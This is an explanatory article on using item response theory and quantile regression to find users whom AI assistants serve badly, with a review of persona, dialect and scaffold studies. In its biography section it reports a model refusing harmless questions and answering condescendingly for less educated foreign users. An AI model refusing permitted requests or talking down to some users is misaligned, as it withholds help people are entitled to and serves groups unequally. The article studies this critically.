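# Item response theory and quantile regression for finding where AI systems serve users worst

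## Average scores, latent scores and quantiles

Item response theory is a family of statistical models for estimating an underlying ability from answers to test questions of unequal difficulty. Quantile regression relates a chosen point in the distribution of an outcome, such as the level that only the lowest tenth fall below, to the characteristics of the cases. Psychologists and testing agencies developed item response theory, and economists developed quantile regression. Evaluators can use them one after the other to look for people whom an AI system serves badly even though its average score is good.

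Suppose an evaluator scores an AI assistant from 0 to 100 on how well it serves each of 100 users. It scores 92 for 95 users and 52 for the other five, so its average is 90. The average alone would not distinguish it from an assistant that scored 90 for every user. The average can also rise while service to those five users gets worse. If an update raised the score for the 95 users from 92 to 93 and lowered it for the other five from 52 to 40, the average would rise to 90.35.

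A quantile is the value below which a stated share of cases falls, so 10% of cases lie below the 0.10 quantile. In the example, the 0.05 quantile is 52. When several values qualify, statisticians by convention take the lowest. Only five of the hundred users have low scores, so the 0.10 quantile is 92, and an evaluator who had chosen that quantile beforehand would have missed those five. The lower tail is the lowest-scoring share of cases, and its meaning depends on the size of the share and the kind of case. The lowest 5% could be users, or it could be the test questions that the assistant most often gets wrong.

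In practice, the five are unlikely to be random. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) collects evidence that language models make more errors for speakers of languages with little training data. For example, on BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday knowledge about different cultures, models did well on questions about the United States and much worse on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. Averages also hide uneven performance across topics. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) measured how evenly models' performance spreads over the subdomains of 19 benchmarks. On the least even benchmarks, thinning out the over-represented subdomains changed the total score substantially.

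The Amharic comparison changes both the culture being asked about and the language of the questions. A lower pass rate could come from harder questions, weaker handling of Amharic, or both. An average cannot separate these explanations, which is the reason for using item response theory.

### Items, respondents and latent scores

An item is one scored question, prompt or task in a test, and a respondent is whatever receives a score. In a school, the respondent is a pupil. In AI evaluation, it is usually a model, or a model inside a scaffold, which is the program that supplies its tools, prompts and retries. The respondent can also be a model serving one particular user, and evaluators need respondents of this kind to find badly served users.

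The results go into a response matrix, a table with one row per respondent and one column per item. An entry may be a pass or fail, a fraction for partial credit, or a blank if the respondent was not given the item. In its textbook on measuring AI systems, the Stanford AIMS Lab treats every AI evaluation, however complex, as producing such a table.

Few people care about the particular items. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, an evaluator who reads "430 of 500 questions" as strong reasoning ability is inferring a hidden property of the system from the items. Psychologists call such a property a construct. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) argues for building AI evaluation around constructs instead of tasks, because nobody can test a general-purpose system on every task its users will bring. A score from an item response model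 does not by itself show that a construct exists as one quantity.

That number is the latent score, written θ, which is the unobserved ability or safety level that the model infers from a respondent's item results. The model accounts for each item's difficulty and discrimination. Difficulty is the latent score at which a respondent has a 50% chance of success on the item, and discrimination is how sharply that chance rises with the latent score around that point. (Both definitions assume that respondents cannot succeed by guessing.) A plain average weights all items equally, even though their discrimination can differ widely. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted such models to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models, and found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark.

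The unit of the latent score is the logit, the log of the odds of success. A 50% chance of success is 0 logits, 73% is 1, 88% is 2 and 95% is 3. A gain of 10 percentage points takes more logits near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going from 50% to 60% takes 0.4 of a logit, while going from 89% to 99% takes 2.5. The zero is a convention, as on the Celsius scale. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* says that differences between latent scores are therefore meaningful if the model fits the data, but ratios are not, so a respondent at 2 is not twice as able as one at 1.

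### When respondents answer different items

Average scores compare respondents fairly on a set of items if every respondent answers every item, but they can mislead when the response matrix has blanks. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) gives an example with two systems. System A has a latent score of 2.0 and is tested only on hard items, with an average difficulty of 1.0. System B has a latent score of −0.5 and is tested only on easy items, with an average difficulty of −1.5. Each system's latent score is one logit above the average difficulty of its items, so each passes about 73% of them. Their average scores are therefore identical, even though their latent scores differ by 2.5 logits.

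An item response model can recover the gap because other respondents have answered the same items. Their results show that system A's items are hard and system B's are easy, and the model accounts for this when it estimates the two systems' latent scores.

Kang then simulated four kinds of evaluation, each with a known true ranking. In the first, modelled on the language benchmark GLUE, every system attempted every task. The other three imitated drug trials, tests of self-driving cars and tests of security products, where some weak systems faced only easy conditions and some strong ones faced mostly hard conditions. Kang ranked the systems by simple average and by a two-parameter item response model, which estimates a difficulty and a discrimination for each item, and compared both rankings with the true one using rank correlation, where 1 means the order is exactly right.

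| Simulated evaluation | Share of matrix filled | Gap between hardest and easiest item | Rank correlation with truth, simple average | Rank correlation with truth, item response model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 100% | 1.61 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drug trials | 65% | 2.50 | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 2.50 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security products | 67% | 3.50 | 0.809 | 1.000 |

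Average scores ranked the security products less accurately than the drugs or the cars, even though the security products had more of their matrix filled, because their items varied the most in difficulty. Ranking by average score put the true second-best security product in fifth place and the true third-best in first.

Which entries are missing matters as much as how many. Kang ran a wider sweep of 150 conditions, with up to 70% of the matrix missing and a difficulty gap of up to 5. When missingness depended on difficulty, the rank correlation of the averages fell as low as 0.24, while that of the item response model stayed at 0.993 or above. The averages never dropped below 0.77 when entries were missing at random.

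These figures favour the item response model, since Kang generated the data from a two-parameter model and then fitted a two-parameter model to them. Kang acknowledges this and presents the exercise as a test of averaging under known conditions. Although it is good evidence that averages become unreliable, it only weakly supports using an item response model to correct them on real results, where the model's assumptions may fail. The method also needs overlap in the items respondents answer, because it cannot link two groups with no items in common. In the simulations, every system answered at least two items and every item had responses from at least three systems.

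Data from users are likely to resemble the bad case. Users write their own prompts, so most of the matrix is blank, and people who ask about tax law in Amharic differ systematically from people who ask for recipes in English. Correcting for difficulty can also hide failures. A user who asks only hard questions and gets mostly wrong answers may receive an ordinary latent score, because the difficulty of the questions accounts for the failures in the model. The raw failure rate is still the right measure of how often the assistant fails this user, since the latent score measures only whether the assistant is less able for them on comparable items.

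### Where the two methods come from

Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, trace item response theory to two independent lines of work. In the United States, L. L. Thurstone placed test questions on the same scale as test takers in 1925, putting each question at the level where half of test takers would answer it correctly. Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service published the first one- and two-parameter models in a 1952 monograph. In the late 1950s Allan Birnbaum replaced Lord's curve with the logistic curve, which is mathematically easier and has been common since. In Denmark, Georg Rasch began developing his own model in 1952 while analysing a military exam, and published it in 1960. His model is equivalent to the one-parameter logistic model.

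Lord chose a model to suit the data, whereas Rasch's followers believed that the model defined what a measurement has to be. In a public debate in 1992, the Chicago psychometrician Benjamin Wright summarized their position as "data must fit, else get better data". This disagreement matters when looking for badly served users, because an evaluator who discards items that do not fit may lose the ones on which a single group struggles.

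In *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) were, by their own account, the first to apply the theory to language processing. Nearly 1,000 crowd workers answered each of two sets of 90 sentence pairs, judging whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The original annotators had all agreed on the answers in the easier set, while one of five had disagreed on each pair in the harder set. After checks of fit, 124 of the 180 pairs remained. Lalor, Wu and Yu then scored a neural network on the workers' scale. It labelled 96.5% of the easier "follows" pairs correctly, but the workers had also found those pairs easy, so its latent score was −0.13, at the 45th percentile of the workers. It labelled only 78.9% of the harder contradictions correctly, but that score was at the 96th percentile.

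The research group Epoch AI has since applied the same idea on a larger scale, combining scores from 41 benchmarks into a single capability index. It compares the difficulty of benchmarks wherever the same models have taken several of them. The index's method paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), describes the approach as similar in spirit to item response theory. Sources disagree about how widely the theory is used. *Position* (2025), a paper calling for an explicit theory of capability in AI evaluation, describes it as the bedrock of current practice, whereas Kang finds that benchmarks overwhelmingly still report simple averages. The first description seems to fit research on evaluation methods better than published leaderboards. Epoch AI and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues both use data in which each row is a model, so the lower tail consists of weak models and contains no users.

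Quantile regression has older roots. *Quantile regression 40 years on* (Koenker, 2017) traces them to the 18th century, when Boscovich and later Laplace fitted lines by minimising the sum of absolute errors instead of squared ones. Edgeworth took this up in 1888, and his version fits a line to the median of the outcome instead of the mean. As far as Koenker knows, nobody thought of fitting other quantiles until he and Gilbert Bassett began to do so in the mid-1970s. That work led to *Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978), published in the economics journal *Econometrica*.

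Koenker objects that ordinary regression estimates effects for an average person who may not exist. Smaller classes, for instance, might help good students and do nothing for weaker ones, or the reverse, and an average effect would conceal either pattern. *Quantile Regression* (Koenker and Hallock, 2001) presents the method as extending ordinary regression from one model of the mean to models for different quantiles. One application is infant birthweight, where doctors worry about the smallest babies rather than the average one.

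Education researchers already use quantile regression to estimate the quantiles of a pupil's current test score given earlier scores, which helps them judge growth and set targets. *Density Regression with Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (2021) criticizes the standard calculation of those targets for using a series of point estimates and ignoring the uncertainty in the estimated quantile curves.

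### Joining the two

In the combined method, the evaluator first fits an item response model to a response matrix in which each row represents a model serving one user. This gives each row a latent score. The evaluator then runs a quantile regression on those scores at a low quantile, such as 0.05 or 0.10, with the user's group and the setting of use as predictors. This estimates how low scores fall for the worst-served users in each group and setting, adjusted for the difficulty of what they asked.

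The method should be judged by whether it reveals weak subgroups that means hide. Often it will add nothing to an ordinary table of group means. If an assistant serves all speakers of a language somewhat worse, for example, the table will show their lower mean. The second step helps when a group has a normal average but a long lower tail. Suppose the 100 users of the opening example all speak one language, and 100 speakers of another language each score 90. The two groups have equal means. The first group scores higher at the median and at the 0.10 quantile, by 92 to 90, but lower at the 0.05 quantile, by 52 to 90.

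Low scores can also arise by chance. If an assistant had a 90% chance of success on every item for every user, and each user supplied ten items, about seven users in a hundred would still see three or more failures. A quantile regression on these scores would find a lower tail even though the assistant served everyone equally well. The method therefore has to find the tails that average scores hide and distinguish them from the tails that short tests produce by chance.

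## How user groups and deployment contexts enter the data

In most AI studies, the rows of the response matrix are models, not users. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data* catalogues 84 benchmarks in which the respondents are models or agents. One of them, the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, has 48 models and 12,257 questions. The 0.10 quantile of those 48 models' latent scores is the fifth-weakest model's score, which gives no information about the users a strong model serves badly.

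### One row for each model, user and context

The evaluator instead needs one latent score for each combination of model, user and context, where context could be the scaffold around the model or the kind of task. If 300 users each work with two models, and with each model in two scaffolds, the response matrix has 1,200 rows. Each row also has a label for the user's group, such as first language or age.

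Pooling each group into a single row would take fewer resources, but it would remove the variation within groups that quantile regression requires. If all Amharic speakers share a row, their results yield one latent score for the whole group. That score works like a mean, so the worst-served Amharic speakers can't be distinguished from the rest.

Each row of safety scores also needs to include information about the user. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2026) defines the safety of advice by the harm it might do to a person who acts on it, given their circumstances. By this definition, the same answer about fasting could be safe for one person and dangerous for someone with diabetes.

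Each row also needs enough items. When every item gives an even chance of success, the standard error of a latent score in a one-parameter model is about 2 divided by the square root of the number of items. That is 1 logit with four items, 0.4 with 25 and 0.2 with 100. Whether 0.4 is good enough depends on how much the respondents differ. Bulut (2026) found in *Model or Scaffold* that coding agents' scores on 25 randomly chosen tasks correlated 0.95 with their scores on all 500. But those agents differed widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 logits. If the users of one assistant had a standard deviation of only 0.5 logits, scores from 25 items would correlate about 0.78 with the true scores, and many of the lowest scores would belong to users who were not among the worst served. The number of users matters too, because the estimate of a low quantile depends on few cases.

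### Low scores across users, items and runs

An assistant that fails one request in ten may be failing every request from a tenth of its users. It may instead be failing certain requests no matter who makes them, such as all questions about a recent change in tax law. Or the failures may be random, so that the same user could ask again and get a good answer. The average success rate is 90% in all three cases. The lower tail across users shows whom the assistant serves badly, the lower tail across items shows which requests go wrong, and the lower tail across repeated runs shows how bad an unlucky attempt can be.

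Benchmarks give plenty of information on items. In Bulut's data, for example, 27 of the 500 coding tasks defeated all 166 agents.

Repeated runs are rarer, but their scores can differ widely. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, a 2025 paper on 15 models, reports simulations that gave a model the same instruction many times. It defines a model's aptitude as the 90th percentile of its scores, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the instruction arrived in pieces over several turns instead of all at once, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. In the multi-turn simulations, the best and worst runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 percentage points.

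*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) applies the same measures to ten models with and without document retrieval. Without retrieval, good and bad runs both declined in the multi-turn setting. With retrieval, the best runs stayed about as good while the worst got worse. A mean would not distinguish this from a general decline. Each configuration had only five runs, so each 10th percentile depends on the one or two worst runs.

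A user whose only conversation went badly may just have been unlucky. To find out, the evaluator has to repeat that user's items. If the score stays low over many repetitions, bad luck is no longer a good explanation.

### Ways of varying the user

The most direct way to vary the user is to recruit different people. This is expensive, so most researchers keep the same test and change the cues about who is asking. They add a short biography to the prompt, rewrite the prompt in another style, or translate it.

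Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, sort these signs into names and other surface markers, writing style and dialect, and stated identity. They recommend keeping the request itself the same for every user. With a name or a biography, the evaluator can easily repeat the request word for word. When the sign is writing style, the wording has to change, so the evaluator can only try to preserve the meaning.

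Translation has the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an evaluation across 83 languages in which models did substantially worse in languages with non-Latin scripts or few digital resources. Part of such a gap in average performance may arise because translation makes some items harder.

### Biographies

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography before each question and compared the results with those for the question alone. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B on 817 questions about common misconceptions from the TruthfulQA benchmark and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. One biography introduces a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate. Another introduces Alexei, who comes from a small Russian village, had little schooling, and writes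 in broken English about fishing and his old car.

All three models were less accurate on TruthfulQA when the user's biography described a non-native English speaker than when there was no biography. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were also less accurate for these users on SciQ. Accuracy fell most for the user described as both a non-native speaker and less educated.

To isolate the effect of education, Poole-Dayan and colleagues wrote pairs of biographies with very similar wording and the same hobbies, one pair for the United States and one for Iran. The table gives the percentage of SciQ questions each model answered correctly.

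| Model | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3-8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude 3 Opus lost 26 points for the less educated Iranian and less than one point for the highly educated Iranian, so neither country nor education alone accounts for the drop. GPT-4's scores hardly changed. Llama 3's results are harder to interpret, because it lost at least 11 points with every biography and did worse for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. But it scored between 89% and 91% with biographies adapted from those of real doctoral students, so the wording of a biography can apparently matter more than the group it is meant to represent.

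Refusals account for some of the lost accuracy. Claude 3 Opus refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no user biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of those to less educated users and under 1% of those to highly educated users. The model also refused to answer questions about nuclear power, anatomy and women's health for less educated users from Iran or Russia, though it answered the same questions for others. This is over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. An evaluator who looked only at users' total scores would see that these users got worse results, but not that the problem was concentrated in a few topics.

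The experiment measured shifts in the mean. Each group consists of one or a few invented people, too few to take a quantile across users. Even so, accuracy can differ a lot within a group. Claude 3 Opus answered 69% of SciQ questions correctly for the less educated Iranian in the table, but 80% for two others in a separate experiment. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the gaps.

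Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the paper at the AAAI conference in January 2026, but all three models were available by mid-2024. Later studies of other models have also found gaps, but not consistently. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested the emotional understanding of 15 models with user profiles in their memory. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 91% without a profile to 80% and 77% in two profile conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost less than three percentage points, and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B gained about six.

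Abeliuk and colleagues used names instead of biographies, asking three models for advice in Spanish under 118 Chilean names that signalled high or low social status. Most differences across the nine domains were small and not statistically significant. The main exception was employment, where GPT-4o mini's tone was more positive towards the high-status names and a judge model rated its answers to them as more helpful, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Qwen-2.5 was more positive towards the low-status names, and the newer Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone.

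Neither study repeats the original experiment on newer models. The questions and the identity cues both changed, so a smaller gap could mean that models have improved or that a name is a weaker cue than a paragraph about village life. Neither study includes the leading proprietary models of 2026.

### Rewritten queries and prompts

Real users with different backgrounds phrase their questions differently, which adding a biography to an unchanged question doesn't capture. In *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM*, Alaofi, Ferro and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rewrite 129 search queries as different people might have typed them. The profiles included a child, a senior, native and non-native speakers of English, a novice and an expert. For a query about nausea from antibiotics, the child's version is about how to feel better when medicine makes you throw up. Alaofi and colleagues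 ran the queries on 15 search systems, not chatbots, and scored how well each system ranked its top ten results.

The main comparison uses the 76 queries of the 2022 test set, because the 2021 set seemed to favour the original wording. The child profile received the worst results. The non-native and novice profiles also scored significantly below the original queries, while the native and expert profiles scored above them. The systems mostly served the same profiles worse, but how much worse depended heavily on the topic.

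These are again differences between means, and the rewriting may have caused some of them. Pairs of human assessors agreed that the new query kept the original meaning in 92% of the non-native examples they checked, but in only 67% of the child examples. GPT-4 also had instructions to misspell words for the child profile, and misspelling alone lowered scores more than any other change of wording. The child profile's low score is therefore weak evidence about real children. The non-native queries may not resemble what non-native speakers write, since the assessors, all native speakers, judged that 62% of the queries fitted the profile.

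*Exploring Robustness of LLMs to Paraphrasing Based on Sociodemographic Factors* (Arora, Karimi and Flek, 2025) describes a similar experiment on language models. Llama 2, which is now several generations old, rewrote 1,954 questions about social situations to match the styles of different age groups and genders. Its accuracy fell from 57.9% on the original questions to 54.6% on those rewritten in the style of people under 20, the largest drop for any group. When the prompt included two worked examples, its accuracy on that style was 61.8%, close to the 62.4% on the originals.

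In *Lost in Translation*, the closest newer work on English proficiency, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real Chinese prompts for writing tasks and had a model translate each into English at several levels of fluency. The levels ran from 1 to 4 on content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling. They gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models, and a judge model rated the responses out of 5.

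A one-point rise in an aspect of fluency went with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in average response quality, so moving from the bottom level to the top on a single aspect would correspond to a rise of 0.12 to 0.42 points. By comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their responses, but poorly organised prompts tended to get poorly organised responses.

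Content and mechanics had the largest effects. The content effect may not be due to English, because prompts at the lowest content level have vague, undeveloped ideas, and a native speaker who wrote one might get an equally poor response. Spelling is a better test, since misspelling a request usually doesn't change its meaning. The regression also models only the mean, and its rows are prompts that aren't grouped by user, so it cannot show whether less fluent writers as a group get slightly worse responses or a few of them get very bad ones.

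### Real and simulated users

For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. Each person chatted with the same GPT-4o agent to change or return an order, for example. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

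This is better evidence about users than any biography, but each person did only four tasks. If everyone in a dialect group had the same chance of success on every task, about 6% of the Standard American English speakers and 13% of the African American Vernacular English speakers would still fail all four. The second percentage is higher because that group's mean is lower. A longer tail would mean that more people failed all four tasks than these percentages, but Seshadri and colleagues compared average success rates, not the spread across people.

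The available studies thus tend to have many users or many items per user, but not both.

| Study | Users in each group | Items per user | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | One or a few biographies | 1,817 questions | Mean accuracy, refusal rate |
| Alaofi and colleagues | One profile | 129 queries, each in three versions | Mean quality of search results |
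| Abeliuk and colleagues | About 60 names | Advice requests in nine domains | Mean tone, helpfulness and style |
| Seshadri and colleagues | About 40 people | 4 tasks | Mean success rate |

Language models can simulate users on as many tasks as the evaluator can pay for, but they don't fully match real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the 165 tasks of τ-bench. It scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled people in behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake. This made the tasks easier and raised the agent's success rate above what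 it achieved with real people.

Simulated users are too much alike, which is their worst defect when the goal is to find badly served users. The worst-served people may be those who write confusingly, lose patience or leave out an order number. If a simulator rarely does any of this, the lower tail of its results will be too short, even if the average is right.

The error also varies by group. Seshadri and colleagues compared success rates with real and simulated users at each level of task difficulty, and the average gap was 11.7 percentage points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for African American Vernacular English speakers. Overall, simulation made the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy. The result for the hardest tasks is partly due to how the researchers selected them, since they chose tasks that a simulated user had failed five times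 out of five. The agent's success rate also depended on which model simulated the user. On the full set of retail tasks, it was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

Simulated users can still help find candidate problems cheaply, such as a dialect in which an agent keeps misreading addresses. Estimating how badly the worst-served tenth of real users fare requires data from real users.

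### Models and scaffolds

The deployment context can matter as much as the user. The same language model may do well in one scaffold and badly in another, and a leaderboard that lists only the combination does not show which part deserves the credit. Bulut separated them by treating the latent score of a coding agent as a sum:

log-odds of success = model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect − task difficulty

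The pair effect is the part of ability that the model and scaffold effects do not explain, such as a gain from a developer tuning the scaffold to one model. Bulut assumes that each effect follows a normal distribution and estimates its variance. Each variance's share of the total indicates how much of the spread in ability is associated with models, scaffolds or particular pairings. If the pair variance were zero, each scaffold would add the same number of logits to every model's ability.

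Bulut applied this to 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents try to fix 500 real problems in open-source software. Each run is one submission that pairs a model with a scaffold. Across all runs, the model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38%, and the specific pairing for 9%.

The 38% is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold and 39 of the 65 scaffolds contain only one model. If a model and a scaffold appear only with each other, and their run scores 2 logits above average, the model could be excellent and the scaffold ordinary, or the reverse. The run shows only their combined effect, so the statistical model divides it according to the overall variances, assigning about 1.06 logits to the model, 0.76 to the scaffold and 0.18 to the pair. It would divide the same score in the same way for any other model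 and scaffold that appear only with each other.

Bulut therefore removed runs until every remaining model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every remaining scaffold had at least two models, then repeated the analysis. Only 35 runs were left, with ten models and ten scaffolds. The table shows the results, with bootstrap intervals in brackets where Bulut gives them. It also includes a replication on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal.

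| Data | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed runs | 35 | 81% (54–93%) | 14% (2–39%) | 5% (2–14%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% (82–93%) | 8% (4–14%) | 4% (2–6%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, crossed runs | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The crossed SWE-bench runs are inconclusive on their own, because the interval for the scaffold's share runs from 2% to 39% and so includes the 38% from the full data. Terminal-Bench is more convincing, because 29 of its 55 models appear in more than one scaffold and most runs made five attempts at each task. Many of its models also ran in a common reference scaffold, Terminus 2. When Bulut estimated the model effects using only the other scaffolds, the results correlated 0.95 with the models' abilities in Terminus 2. The benchmarks differ in tasks, dates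 and models, but both suggest that the model matters much more than the scaffold.

Predictions for untried pairings of model and scaffold support the same conclusion. On SWE-bench, Bulut's method missed the success rate of these runs by an average of 7.4 percentage points, while the mean of the same model's other runs missed by 7.2. On Terminal-Bench, the errors were 4.1 and 4.9 points respectively, so knowing the scaffold helped a little.

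The pair's 5% share measures average spread, and some pairings fall much further below expectation. In the crossed SWE-bench runs, the pair effect has a standard deviation of about 0.56 logits. If it is normally distributed, as Bulut assumes, one pairing in ten performs at least 0.7 logits below the level expected from its model and scaffold. On a task with an expected success rate of 50%, that means a rate of 33% or less. With a scaffold from the company EPAM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had its best result, 53%, but GPT-4o reached only 26%, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. On both benchmarks, Bulut's tests reject a purely additive model.

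The pair effect includes differences between scaffold versions, attempt limits and runs, as well as how well the model and scaffold suit each other. When Bulut predicted repeat submissions of the same pairing, the 95% intervals contained the actual result only 58% of the time, so submissions with identical labels can differ by more than measurement error.

Faulty records can also mislead a search for low scores, because a broken file looks just like an agent that fails every task, and a search of the lower tail will find it first. Bulut dropped two SWE-bench runs whose files contradicted their reported results, including one that had reportedly solved 69.6% of tasks but whose file marked every task as a failure. Including them would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67.

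Bulut's rows are agents, so the lower tail in these data still contains no users. The same equation could include terms for the user and for how the user's group interacts with the model and scaffold, but the same difficulty would arise if different groups used the system in different contexts. If Amharic speakers mostly used an assistant through a phone app and English speakers through a browser, a low score for the Amharic speakers could come from the language or from the app. Having people from each group use both the app and the browser would separate the two effects. It would be preferable for the evaluator to assign people at random, because those who choose the app may differ in other ways from those who choose the browser.

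## How item response models estimate a score from mixed test items

An item response model gives the chance of success on an item as a function of the respondent's latent score and the item's properties. The evaluator estimates those properties from the whole response matrix, then uses them to estimate a latent score for each row.

### The one-, two- and three-parameter models

The simplest formula is Rasch's one-parameter logistic model:

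P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability that the respondent succeeds on the item, θ is the respondent's latent score, b is the item's difficulty, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The log-odds of success are θ − b. A respondent with a latent score of 2 therefore has about 2.7 times the odds of success of a respondent with a score of 1 on any item, regardless of its difficulty.

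Stanford AIMS Lab proves that, in this model, the number of successes contains all the information in the results about θ. If two users each pass 12 of the same 20 items, they get the same latent score, even if one passed the hardest items and failed the easiest.

The two-parameter model adds the item's discrimination, a:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Raising θ by one unit raises the log-odds of success by the item's discrimination, *a*, so an item with discrimination 1.5 gives an increase of 1.5 logits. (Some versions of the model multiply *a* by 1.702, which makes their discriminations smaller by that factor.) When discriminations differ, the item that is harder for a weak respondent can be easier for a strong one. Suppose one item has discrimination 0.5 and difficulty 0, and another has discrimination 2 and difficulty 0.5. A respondent at θ = −1 has a 38% chance of success on the first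 item and 5% on the second, while a respondent at θ = 2 has a 73% chance on the first and 95% on the second.

Discrimination also affects how much passing an item counts. Briggs's *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT* describes a two-item test in which the first item has discrimination 1 and difficulty 0, and the second has discrimination 2 and difficulty 2. A respondent who passes only the first item gets a latent score of 1.05, while one who passes only the second gets about 2.1. The second respondent scores higher because the second item has higher discrimination, not because it is harder. In the two-parameter model, the latent score on a fixed set of items depends only on the sum of the discriminations of the items passed.

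The effect also appears in real results. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, plotted models' latent scores against their plain averages on school-level questions about government and politics. The points formed separate curved bands, one made up mostly of models derived from Mistral. When they weighted each question by its discrimination, the two main bands almost merged. As they point out, this follows from how the method calculates latent scores and doesn't show that the families answer alike. *Position* warns that readers can misinterpret such differences unless they are told that a latent score and an accuracy define capability differently.

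The three-parameter model allows for success by guessing:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The new symbol c is the chance of success for a respondent with a very low latent score. For a question with four answer options, c should be about 0.25, which gives a respondent whose latent score equals the difficulty a 62.5% chance of success instead of 50%. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) interprets c more broadly, to include any success that does not depend on knowledge. For instance, a weak model might pass a safety item because it misunderstood a harmful request. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth parameter, d, which sets the maximum chance of success below 1 for items that even the best models sometimes fail.

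The evidence is mixed on how many parameters AI data can support. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a model with equal discriminations did not fit any of their eight safety benchmarks. They also compared the statistical models on two standard criteria that reward fit and penalise extra parameters. Adding guessing improved one criterion on a single benchmark, and the other never favoured more than two parameters. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, found that the two- and three-parameter models predicted hidden results no better than the one-parameter model across 22 datasets, which they attribute to having too few AI models. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), which used only nine AI models, richer formulas fitted the visible results better but predicted hidden ones worse in three of four categories.

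These findings are compatible. Items can differ in discrimination even when there is too little data to estimate the differences well, and a model that uses poor estimates may predict worse than one that assumes all items discriminate equally. The one-parameter model is therefore safer when there are few respondents.

### Graded, repeated and fractional results

Many AI evaluations don't produce a simple pass or fail. If a judge rates answers as 0, 1 or 2, the evaluator can use the graded response model, which gives each item one discrimination and a separate difficulty for each step up the scale:

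P(rating of k or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − bₖ)))

Suppose a is 1.5, the difficulty of reaching a rating of 1 is −1, and the difficulty of reaching 2 is 1. A respondent at θ = 0 then has an 82% chance of at least a 1 and an 18% chance of a 2. Subtracting gives 18% for a 0, 64% for a 1 and 18% for a 2. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to ratings from language models used as judges.

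An evaluator can give a model the same item many times in separate sessions, whereas a person would remember the item after seeing it once. The result is a count, such as seven successes in ten runs. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) models such counts with the one-parameter formula and a binomial distribution. Repeated runs make each entry in the response matrix more precise, but they don't add items or respondents.

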